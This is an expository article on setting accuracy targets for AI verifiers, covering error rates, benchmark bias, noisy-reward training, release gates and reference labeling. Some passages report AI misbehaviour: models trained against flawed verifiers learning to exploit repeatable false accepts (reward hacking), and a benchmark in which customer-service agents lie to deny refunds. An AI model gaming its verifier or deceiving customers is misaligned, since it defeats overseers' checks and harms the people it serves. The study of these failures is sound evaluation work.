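# Setting accuracy targets for AI verifiers, resolving disputed verdicts, and validating verifiers independently

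## What an AI verifier does and how its errors are counted

An AI verifier is a system that judges whether another AI system's output is correct or acceptable. It receives an item, which is an output paired with the task it answers, and returns a verdict, usually accept or reject. Some verifiers are short programs, and others are large language models (LLMs) instructed to act as judges. A few are agents, which are LLMs that can open files, run code and work through many steps on their own. Developers use verifiers because a model under training or test produces far more than people can read, and expert labeling is expensive.

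*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of what a verifier does. A web-browsing agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set sensible filters (certified cars, 2019 or newer, within 200 miles, lowest price first) and then picked a car. A human annotator reviewed the record and was inclined to trust it. The team's verifier found a cheaper listing in the filtered results, so the right verdict is to reject the agent's answer even though its search was sound.

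Rosset and colleagues define a verifier as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory (the record of what the agent did and saw) and returns a judgment, in the simplest case 1 or 0. Their own system, the Universal Verifier, judges process and outcome separately, because an agent can do its work properly without achieving the user's goal. For example, if an agent finds the right product but then hits a login wall, the Universal Verifier gives it full marks for process and a fail for outcome. An accuracy target therefore needs to specify which of these judgments it applies to.

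### Four kinds of verifier

For software, the usual verifier is a set of program tests that run the code and compare the result with what the task requires. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench* that verifiers are hard to write because they must accept every valid solution and reject everything else, whereas a solver needs only one valid solution. They had 19 models write executable verifiers for 222 agent tasks and ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, and every model was worse at accepting than at rejecting. Much of this apparent strictness came from broken verifiers. In the records the team analyzed, at least 87.9% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case of their task. For one banking task, Astra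 left a harmless look-up query off its list of permitted tools, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

When a task has a known answer, the verifier can compare the output with it. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the verifier takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns 1 if the two answers are consistent and 0 if not. A rule that compares strings will miss equivalent answers that are written differently, such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride". The software's settings can also change the verdict. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), two configurations of one answer-checking library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of equivalent answers. A language model can make the comparison instead of rule-based software. *VerifyBench* found that models specially trained for this were the most accurate (the best reached 96.48% in chemistry)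 but still missed some correct answers in unusual wording.

Many tasks have no single right answer, and the usual verifier for these is an LLM judge with a rubric, a list of criteria that the output should meet. The Universal Verifier is one such judge. It writes the rubric from the task alone, before it has access to the agent's work, and then scores each criterion against the most relevant screenshots. An early version did both steps at once and produced criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done, so Rosset and colleagues separated them. Early rubrics also contained phantom criteria, which nobody had asked for. When the task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and the artists' songs on Spotify, for example, the rubric also required ticket information and links.

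Some LLM judges return a score instead of a verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model rate a run on a 20-level scale, then average the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This produces a finer score and fewer ties, which helps with ranking candidates. To accept or reject a run, someone still has to pick a cut-off, and moving it to reduce wrong accepts increases wrong rejects, and vice versa.

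LLM judges are popular, but how well they apply rubrics is not well settled. *Rubricon* (2026) compared judges with expert graders on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion, and GPT-5 mini did best. Its judgments matched each other across eight repeated runs on 97.2% of criteria, but this measures consistency, not accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake in every run. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on harder material, such as long research reports and coding by agents, and found substantial noise even in advanced models.

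A verifier that gathers its own evidence does not have to rely on the record. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among several language-model roles. One derives the acceptance conditions from the task, without access to the agent's account of what it did. Others propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, so no model can award a pass by itself. In one case, the task was to compute the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a small matrix faster than a standard library does. A candidate program had passed the benchmark's tests, which checked correctness on a single random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program violated the condition stated in the task.

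Sun and colleagues also had the system choose among five attempts at each of 36 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts. It ranked a passing attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' method using the same underlying model. The system's verification does not prove that an attempt is correct, since it verified a failing attempt on two of the six tasks it got wrong. When it ran alongside a working agent, the job took roughly ten times as long.

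Each kind of verifier tends to err in one direction, though there are exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifiers in training. Rule-based answer checkers mostly reject too much. At least 99% of the mathematical answers they accept are right, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, and on general-science questions 42% to 65%. Test suites written by people tend to accept too much. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. LLM judges also tend to accept too much, and one passed 33.6% of the wrong answers on a standard set of mathematics problems. But another model-based verifier in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, and the model-written tests in Yin and colleagues' study go against the pattern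 for tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. That seems right, and it means that a verifier's error rates can't be inferred from its type.

### What the verdicts are for

The most visible use of an AI verifier is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. The score is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, so different verifiers can give different scores for the same work. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, the built-in verifier accepted 90.6% of the outputs from an agent running GPT-5 and 74.6% of those from the smaller Fara-7B. When Rosset and colleagues rescored the same runs with the Universal Verifier, the scores fell to 71.0% and 37.9%, and the gap between the agents grew from 16 percentage points to 33.

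In training, the verdict becomes the reward. The model produces several responses to a prompt, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training procedure makes the rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi note that this amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false accepts. Developers also use verdicts to filter training data, often with the same verifier that produces their published scores. *CUA-Universe* (2026), on agents that operate desktop software, uses one LLM judge for both filtering and scoring. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching, a mathematical equivalence checker, an LLM judge and code execution for different question sets, and uses each for both reward and evaluation. Errors in a shared verifier are hard to notice because training the model to produce responses the verifier accepts also raises its benchmark score.

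The third use is deciding whether to release a model. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, mostly from Meta, 2025) says that measurements from LLM judges and human labelers feed directly into release decisions. OpenAI's 2026 post *Path to Astra* describes a release check of this kind. The company's rules put a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Automated methods made up part of the assessment of Astra before release.

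### Counting the errors

A verifier is measured by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the answers treated as true for that measurement. The labels are usually set by people and can be wrong. The verifier can accept or reject a correct output, and it can accept or reject an incorrect one. The table that counts these four results is called a confusion matrix. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct. It accepts 95% of the correct outputs and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones.

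| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 665 correct accepts | 35 false rejects | 700 |
| Output is incorrect | 60 false accepts | 240 correct rejects | 300 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call these cells, from left to right and top to bottom, true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Each of the usual rates is one number in the table divided by another.

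| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also recall) | Share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts | 665 / 700 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of incorrect outputs that the verifier rejects | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| False-accept rate | One minus specificity | 60 / 300 = 20% |
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are correct | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
| Precision | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 665 / 725 = 91.7% |
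| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 905 / 1,000 = 90.5% |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the confusion matrix, so neither depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. That mix, the base rate, describes the outputs and not the verifier. Precision and accuracy depend on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity, so the same verifier will show a different precision on a weaker model's outputs.

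Accuracy is the figure that people quote most, and it can flatter badly. A "verifier" that accepted all 1,000 outputs would be 70% accurate and useless. Collot and colleagues have a real case with two judges looking for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. One judge caught 76% of them and had an accuracy of 85%. The other caught 57% and had an accuracy of 90%, so accuracy favors the judge that misses more. A judge that never flagged anything would have reached 91.7% and beaten both. (Their "positive" result is a violation, where in the tables above it is a correct output. Swapping the convention swaps sensitivity with specificity, and precision turns into a different quantity altogether, so it pays to check which one a paper uses.)

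The raw accept rate is also misleading, though less obviously. In the example the verifier accepts 725 outputs, so a benchmark would report 72.5% when the truth is 70%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, leaving a bias of 2.5 percentage points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge generally biases the score upward when few outputs are correct and downward when most are.

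Published error rates do not always use the denominators defined above. *CUA-Universe* reports a false-negative rate of 5.2% for its judge, because 25 of the 480 runs the judge rejected were fully successful. This calculation divides by the rejected outputs, whereas the definition above divides by the correct ones. In the 1,000-output example, dividing by rejected outputs gives 35 / 275, or 12.7%, and dividing by correct outputs gives 35 / 700, or 5%. Rosset and colleagues divide by accepted outputs. They took 30 runs that another benchmark's human annotators had labeled successful, judged 8 of them to be failures, and reported a false-positive rate of about 0.27, which is one minus precision. Neither calculation is wrong in itself, but the results are not comparable with false-accept or false-reject rates as defined above.

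### What the counts leave open

Whether 90.5% accuracy is good enough depends on how the verifier is used, which the confusion matrix doesn't show. Sixty bad outputs among 725 accepted ones might be tolerable on a leaderboard. In training, the model could learn to imitate those 60, and at a release gate even one could be too many. So someone has to decide how accurate the verifier must be for a given use, and which of the two errors the target should limit.

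The matrix also treats the reference label as correct by definition, so all 95 items in the example where the verifier and the label differ count as the verifier's mistakes. But the label may be wrong. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their own verdicts on outcomes (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. They may have missed real failures, as with the Porsche, or some of them may have deferred to a confident explanation. The number of changed verdicts doesn't show which happened, so a separate procedure is needed to decide who is right when the verifier and the label disagree.

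The people who build a verifier often also report how accurate it is. Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier, wrote the guidelines for what counts as success, and used the verifier's own verdicts as the reference labels when they compared it with the built-in verifiers of three benchmarks. They also brought in outside annotators through the company Browserbase, though one of the paper's co-authors works there. These overlaps don't make their numbers wrong, but a developer who wants to rely on the verifier needs a check from someone who has less of a stake in the result, access to the system, and enough skill to judge the work that the verifier judges.

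## Choosing the accuracy a verifier must reach

A requirement of "90% accuracy" is incomplete unless it specifies the base rate, because accuracy depends on it. The verifier in the 1,000-output example (95% sensitivity, 80% specificity) was 90.5% accurate when 700 outputs were correct. A weaker model or a harder set of tasks might yield only 100 correct outputs.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
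|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Output is incorrect | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The same verifier is now 81.5% accurate, while a program that rejected everything would be 90% accurate. The verifier's precision has dropped from 91.7% to 34.5%, so about two in three of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

### From a wanted precision to a false-accept rate

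People who use accepted outputs mostly care about precision, and precision translates into a limit on the false-accept rate. Write b for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and f for the false-accept rate. A share Se × b of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a share f × (1 − b) is incorrect and accepted, which gives

precision = Se × b / (Se × b + f × (1 − b)).

Solving for f, with P as the precision wanted, gives

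f ≤ Se × b × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − b)).

For 95% precision at a base rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 90%, the highest permissible false-accept rate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.7), or about 2%. The verifier in the example accepts 20% of incorrect outputs, about ten times that limit. The next table gives the limit for other cases, also at 90% sensitivity.

| Base rate | For 90% precision | For 95% precision | For 99% precision |
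|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23.3% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Raising a verifier's sensitivity barely raises the limit on the share of incorrect outputs it can accept. In the 30% case, even a verifier that accepted every correct output could accept at most 2.3% of incorrect ones. The base rate affects the limit far more, but a developer has to label a sample of outputs to learn it, and it changes whenever the model or the tasks change. The cautious choice is to set the limit for the lowest base rate likely to occur in use.

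### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is Se × b + f × (1 − b). The example verifier's score is 2.5 points too high at a base rate of 70% and 17.5 points too high at 10%. The error is largest at the extremes, where the score is too high by f if no output is correct and too low by 1 − Se if all of them are. A developer who wants every score within 2 percentage points of the truth, whatever the model, therefore needs both f and 1 − Se to be 2% or below.

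Ranking models requires less accuracy from the verifier. If the verifier has the same two error rates on both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Se − f, a quantity called Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.75, so a true gap of 60 points is measured as 45 and the models stay in the correct order.

A verifier's error rates often differ between the models it scores. When Rosset and colleagues scored the built-in verifiers of three web benchmarks against the Universal Verifier, all three had a higher false-accept rate for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B. The rates for GPT-5 and Fara-7B, respectively, were 0.72 and 0.60 on WebVoyager, 0.49 and 0.23 on Online-Mind2Web, and 0.49 and 0.25 on WebTailBench. If two agents both truly succeeded on 40% of tasks, and the verifier was equally sensitive to both, the WebTailBench difference alone would put the agent with the higher false-accept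 rate about 14 points ahead. An accuracy target for a leaderboard therefore has to hold for each model on it, because an average across models can hide differences that distort the ranking.

### Resampling until an output passes

Some systems draw outputs until the verifier accepts one, and submit that one. Retrying doesn't make up for a mediocre verifier. On every try, the chance of an output that is correct and accepted is Se × b, and the chance of one that is incorrect and accepted is f × (1 − b). Earlier rejections don't change the ratio between these chances, so the first accepted output is correct with a probability equal to the precision, however many tries it takes.

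More tries only make it less likely that the system ends with nothing to submit. For the example verifier, on a task that the model gets right 10% of the time:

| Tries allowed | Submits a correct output | Submits an incorrect output | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 52.3% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 34.5% | 65.3% | 0.2% |

With a perfect verifier, 20 tries would succeed 88% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula and shows that false accepts lower the success rate by at most the number of tries multiplied by the average false-accept rate, compared with a verifier that has the same sensitivity but never accepts a wrong output. At a false-accept rate of 1%, five tries lose at most 5 percentage points, so false accepts matter little when there are few tries, but with many tries the verifier's precision limits the success rate.

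When tasks vary in difficulty, precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, falls as the model gets more tries. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. With one try per task, precision is 76%. With unlimited tries, every task eventually yields an accepted output, so the hard tasks contribute as many as the easy ones and precision drops to 63%.

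Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that on two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, models that were less accurate on a single try also produced more false accepts. As a result, no number of tries let a weak model match the single-try accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong submissions, the best number of tries was often below 10. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted at every number of samples, and that false accepts were more common on harder benchmarks. A verifier for resampling therefore needs a precision target specifically for hard tasks, because those tasks get the extra tries.

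### Training

Training has a different kind of threshold. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, uses how far an answer's reward is above or below the average for its prompt. A correct answer receives an average reward of Se, and an incorrect one receives f. Only the difference, J = Se − f, pushes the model toward correct answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this to model how the share of incorrect answers changes over training. The share shrinks when J is above zero, stays constant when J is zero, and grows until incorrect answers take over when J is negative. Since J equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the two rates must add up to more than 100% for the share to shrink. The base rate doesn't affect this threshold. The program above that rejects everything was 90% accurate, but its J is zero, so a model learns nothing from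 it.

Their experiments, which trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise, reproduced the boundary at a J of zero. The theory also predicts that when J is above zero, noise slows learning without changing the final result, but real training stops at some point. Gupta and Joshi's table of the study's results shows that at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the noise was false rejects and 14.6 when most was false accepts, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. A positive J is therefore only a minimum requirement, and false accepts do somewhat more harm than false rejects at the same J.

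It is harder to determine how much noise is tolerable above that minimum. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and corrupted the test results at fixed rates. At rates up to 20%, the model's average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the clean run. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially. The title overstates these results, because the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and Plesner and colleagues say explicitly that they establish no accuracy threshold.

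Their main form of noise was also less harmful than the others they tried. It inverted the results for a whole group of answers at once, so a corrupted group pushed the model in the wrong direction, but the more numerous clean groups outweighed it. When they corrupted single answers or single tests, 10% noise lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points, compared with about 1 point for whole groups. They drew new noise each time a problem came up, so their experiments leave out the persistent errors that a real verifier makes.

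Studies that measure verifiers by plain accuracy have contradictory results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Yan and colleagues (whose benchmark is also called VerifyBench, but is not the one by Li and colleagues) in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. This suggests a threshold between the two figures, but Gupta and Joshi also cite Lv and colleagues, who inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, making them only 60% accurate. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards.

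Some of that tolerance may be specific to Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise in the same study. Another team raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21.4 points using entirely random rewards. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

The better explanation for the contradiction is that a model can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause a repeatable false accept that depends on something it writes. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, training with a verifier that wrongly rewarded the string "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a real LLM judge that too readily rewarded the opening words of an argument, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Such an error can be rare when training starts, so it may barely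 affect the error rate measured on a fixed set of outputs.

Plesner and colleagues may have found a naturally occurring example. They replaced the tests with a small LLM judge that accepted over 90% of correct programs but had lower precision than a larger judge. The model trained with the small judge peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.900 with real tests, and then got worse while the small judge's rewards kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and each judged a different model's outputs, so the experiment can't show which property of the small judge caused the worse results. Gupta and Joshi list the paper as advice to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues now say they don't claim that either precision or sensitivity is preferable in general.

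False rejects are easier to repair than false accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a fast rule-based checker rejects. The training procedure uses the results to estimate the false-reject rate and correct for it. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, this gains 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone. For training, then, a developer can set a loose target for sensitivity and should focus on reducing false accepts.

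A verifier's error rates also change during use. One verifier in the survey, which worked without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That result comes from outside training, but a model also gets stronger as it trains. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and running adversarial probes for false accepts. A J comfortably above zero at both points, with no trigger found by a serious search, is a defensible target, whereas a single accuracy figure is not.

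### Release gates

At a gate, false accepts and false rejects cause different losses, which determine the target. Let A be the loss from a false accept and R the loss from a false reject. If an output is correct with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × A from accepting it and q × R from rejecting it. Accepting has the lower expected loss only if q is above A / (A + R). If A is 19 times R, accepted outputs must be at least 95% likely to be correct. If A is 99 times R, they must be at least 99% likely to be correct. The earlier table converts these precision levels into false-accept rates.

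The choice between two verifiers also depends on how bad a false accept is compared with a false reject. Suppose a stricter verifier than the one in the example accepts 70% of correct outputs and 2% of incorrect ones. On 1,000 outputs, 700 of them correct, the verifier in the example makes 60 false accepts and 35 false rejects, while the stricter one makes 6 false accepts and 210 false rejects. The stricter verifier makes more than twice as many mistakes (216 against 95), but it is the better choice if a false accept is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false reject.

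When even one false accept is unacceptable, the accuracy target should be based on the chance of any false accept, not on average cost. Suppose 300 incorrect outputs reach the gate and the verifier errs independently on each. With a false-accept rate of 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a false-accept rate of about one in 5,800. A few hundred test items are too few to demonstrate a rate that low, so this kind of gate needs another check behind the verifier.

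### Targets in published work

Few teams publish a pass target before using a verifier. One exception is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in which a customer-service agent has a commercial reason to deny customers a refund or other remedy that the rules entitle them to. An LLM judge reads each dialogue and decides whether the agent lied. The team required every candidate judge to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 against human labels, with at most 15% false positives, on each of two sets of 30 dialogues. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The team used one set to develop the grading prompt and labeled the other after finalizing the prompt.

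"False positives" here are the share of the judge's lie labels that the human consensus rejected, or one minus precision. The same limit on that share permits false accusations in a larger fraction of honest dialogues when lying is more common. In the main experiments, agents lied in about 22% of dialogues when they had only an incentive to lie and 63% when they were instructed to. For a judge that catches 90% of lies, the 15% limit would permit false accusations in about 4% of honest dialogues in the first condition and 27% in the second.

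Two of the five candidates, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because it scored 0.638 on the development set, although it scored a perfect 1.000 on the other set. Its kappa over both sets combined was 0.811, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 0.815, and GPT-5.1 became the benchmark's official judge. On 30 evenly split items, changing a single verdict moves kappa by about 0.07, so a candidate could pass or fail because of one dialogue.

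The team then had the other candidates regrade stored dialogues, which gives some idea of whether the gate selected the right judges. All of them, including the three that had failed, supported the same qualitative findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deception rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 3.4 points on average. Those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had passed, differed by 6.8 points, partly because the software counted its malformed outputs as "no lie". The gate did exclude GPT-5.4 mini, which differed from GPT-5.1 by 27 points on how often customers detected a lie. These comparisons are with GPT-5.1, not human labels, so they can't show which judge was right. The appendix that describes the gate gives the 0.70 and 15% thresholds without deriving either.

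Rosset and colleagues set no pass mark for the Universal Verifier in advance. They justified the verifier by comparing it first with older verifiers and then with people. The table gives their results on task outcomes. The first figure in each cell is for 140 runs that in-house experts labeled, and the second is for 106 runs that outside annotators labeled.

| Verifier | Underlying model | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Kappa with human labels |
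|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The newer model accounts for much of the drop in false accepts, but it also made the older verifiers reject more successful runs. The Universal Verifier has the best kappa on both sets, but it still rejects almost a third of successful runs. That is tolerable for selecting training data but a drawback for a benchmark, because it lowers scores.

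The published rates imply that only about 17% of the outside-labeled runs were successes, compared with 58% of the in-house runs. When successes are this rare, even a false-accept rate of 8%, which the paper describes as near zero, makes many of the accepted runs wrong. By the precision formula, about 99% of the in-house runs that the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with only about 64% of the accepted outside-labeled runs, according to the human labels.

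The same team did use an explicit rule when they had an AI agent improve the verifier's prompts. The agent had to raise kappa without raising the false-accept rate, and the system automatically undid any change that broke the rule. This treats false accepts as the worse error without requiring the team to decide how much worse. But the rule only keeps the verifier from getting worse, and doesn't define how accurate it must be.

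Kwok and colleagues report pairwise accuracy for LLM-as-a-Verifier. This is the share of pairs, each with one successful and one failed attempt at a task, in which the successful attempt gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The measure suits a system that picks the best of several attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, finer scoring raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining three criteria brought it to 78.3%. An earlier post by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported 78.9%.

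They justify the method by how much it raises task success. With five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, choosing by the verifier's score raised success on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier gained 3.4 of a possible 9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, choosing from a pool of attempts by three models raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, a gain of 2.1 of a possible 8.3 points. The best of those models alone scored 76.8%, so the practical gain was 1.4 points. On medical tasks, success rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

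This is good evidence that the verifier is useful, since it measures task success, which is what a user wants. It doesn't give a pairwise accuracy that others could adopt as a target, because the gain depends on how often the attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. The treatment of ties also matters. In one case that Kwok and colleagues ran 100 times, a conventional judge using a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. Their own method, which uses 20 levels, preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Their method is better when the verifier has to pick one attempt, but worse for someone who would rather send ties to a person. Task success also depends on the benchmark's tests, and such tests can pass wrong work. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified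 tasks, an attacker found a wrong repair that passed.

### What a target can rest on

A target derived from the consequences of errors is the best justified, but it requires numbers that people rarely have. The base rate is uncertain, and reasonable people will disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. False rejects delay the developer and waste work, while the harm of a false accept may fall on users, which is a reason not to let the developer alone decide how to weigh the two. In training, the consequences can't be estimated from the error rates without also knowing whether the model can exploit the errors.

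Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is an easier target to defend, but it is a low bar when annotators often disagree. Rosset and colleagues use this comparison to support the Universal Verifier, whose kappa of 0.58 with outside annotators is just above the modest 0.53 to 0.57 that the annotators reached among themselves. The result also depends on when the annotators judge. Their kappa with the verifier was 0.39 before they saw its reasoning and 0.63 afterwards. Kappa counts both kinds of error, so a verifier can match people on it while making many more false accepts and fewer false rejects. A verifier used in training also faces a model that has thousands of steps to learn what it will wrongly accept, which human annotators do not.

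A conventional target, such as a kappa of 0.70, makes studies look comparable and avoids debate over what the target should be. But it doesn't account for how the verifier will be used, and it isn't even a constant standard. The verifier in the running example has a kappa of 0.77 when 700 of the 1,000 outputs are correct and 0.42 when 100 are, so it meets the target on one model's outputs and falls far short on another's. A conventional target does have the advantage that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. A target derived from consequences can have the same advantage if the developer writes it down before testing begins.

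## Building the reference labels

A 2% limit on false accepts means little if the reference labels are wrong more often than that. Take the 1,000 outputs from before, 700 of them correct, and suppose the labelers mark 5% of the correct outputs (35) as incorrect and 5% of the incorrect ones (15) as correct. They then label 320 outputs "incorrect" in all. A perfect verifier accepts the 35 correct outputs among those 320, so its measured false-accept rate is 10.9%, although its true rate is zero.

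### Drawing the items and writing the rule

The developer starts by drawing a random sample of outputs from the model and tasks that the verifier will face. An old benchmark or a weaker model's outputs are easier to get, but they can have a different base rate and different kinds of error. The developer can check for this without labels by comparing the verifier's acceptance rates on the sample and in live use. If the verifier accepts 60% of the sample and 80% of live outputs, the sample doesn't resemble live use. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, points out that holding examples back from development doesn't make them representative.

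A random sample may contain too few hard items to measure the verifier's performance on them, so developers often add more. That's fine if they keep track of the proportions. Suppose hard tasks produce 10% of incorrect outputs in use but half of those in the labeled set, and the verifier accepts 20% of the incorrect outputs on hard tasks and 2% on routine ones. The unweighted false-accept rate is 11%. Weighted by the proportions in use, it is 3.8%.

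The next step is to write the labeling rule, which defines a correct output. Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Both reviewers are careful, but they are applying different criteria. A trial on a few dozen items will usually expose a gap like this in the rule, because most of the disagreements will involve the same criterion. If most involve the same labeler instead, the problem is more likely to be that person's labeling.

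The rule also affects who should do the labeling. In Tallam's example, an official knows whether the chatbot quoted a regulation accurately, while a citizen knows whether it's possible to follow the instructions. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, since experts in one experiment correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers.

### Labeling without sight of the verdict

Labelers should see the task, the output and the evidence, but nothing that the verifier produced, even though confirming or correcting its verdict would probably be faster. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this kind of shortcut with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme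 counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as choices already highlighted on the screen.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it chose between 81% and 87%, and naming AI as the source made little difference. Workers given suggestions felt more confident in their answers but took longer, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions.

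GPT-4's average F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity, with a maximum of 1) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its answers were the same in both cases. A developer who showed labelers the verifier's suggestions could therefore make a failing verifier pass without changing it.

The usual quality checks don't catch anchoring, where labelers start from a suggestion and stay close to it. Agreement among labelers goes up because they all lean on the same suggestion. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen already highlighted the themes. Workers failed 11.6% of the comprehension questions that Schroeder and colleagues hid among the items, with no significant difference between the groups, so these questions can catch people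 who aren't reading but not people who are anchoring. Anchoring can be caught by having other people label a random part of the set blind and comparing the results.

Crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task may be unusually easy to sway, but some evidence suggests that experts anchor too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched an LLM's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The annotators who reviewed the Universal Verifier's reasoning also moved toward its verdicts.

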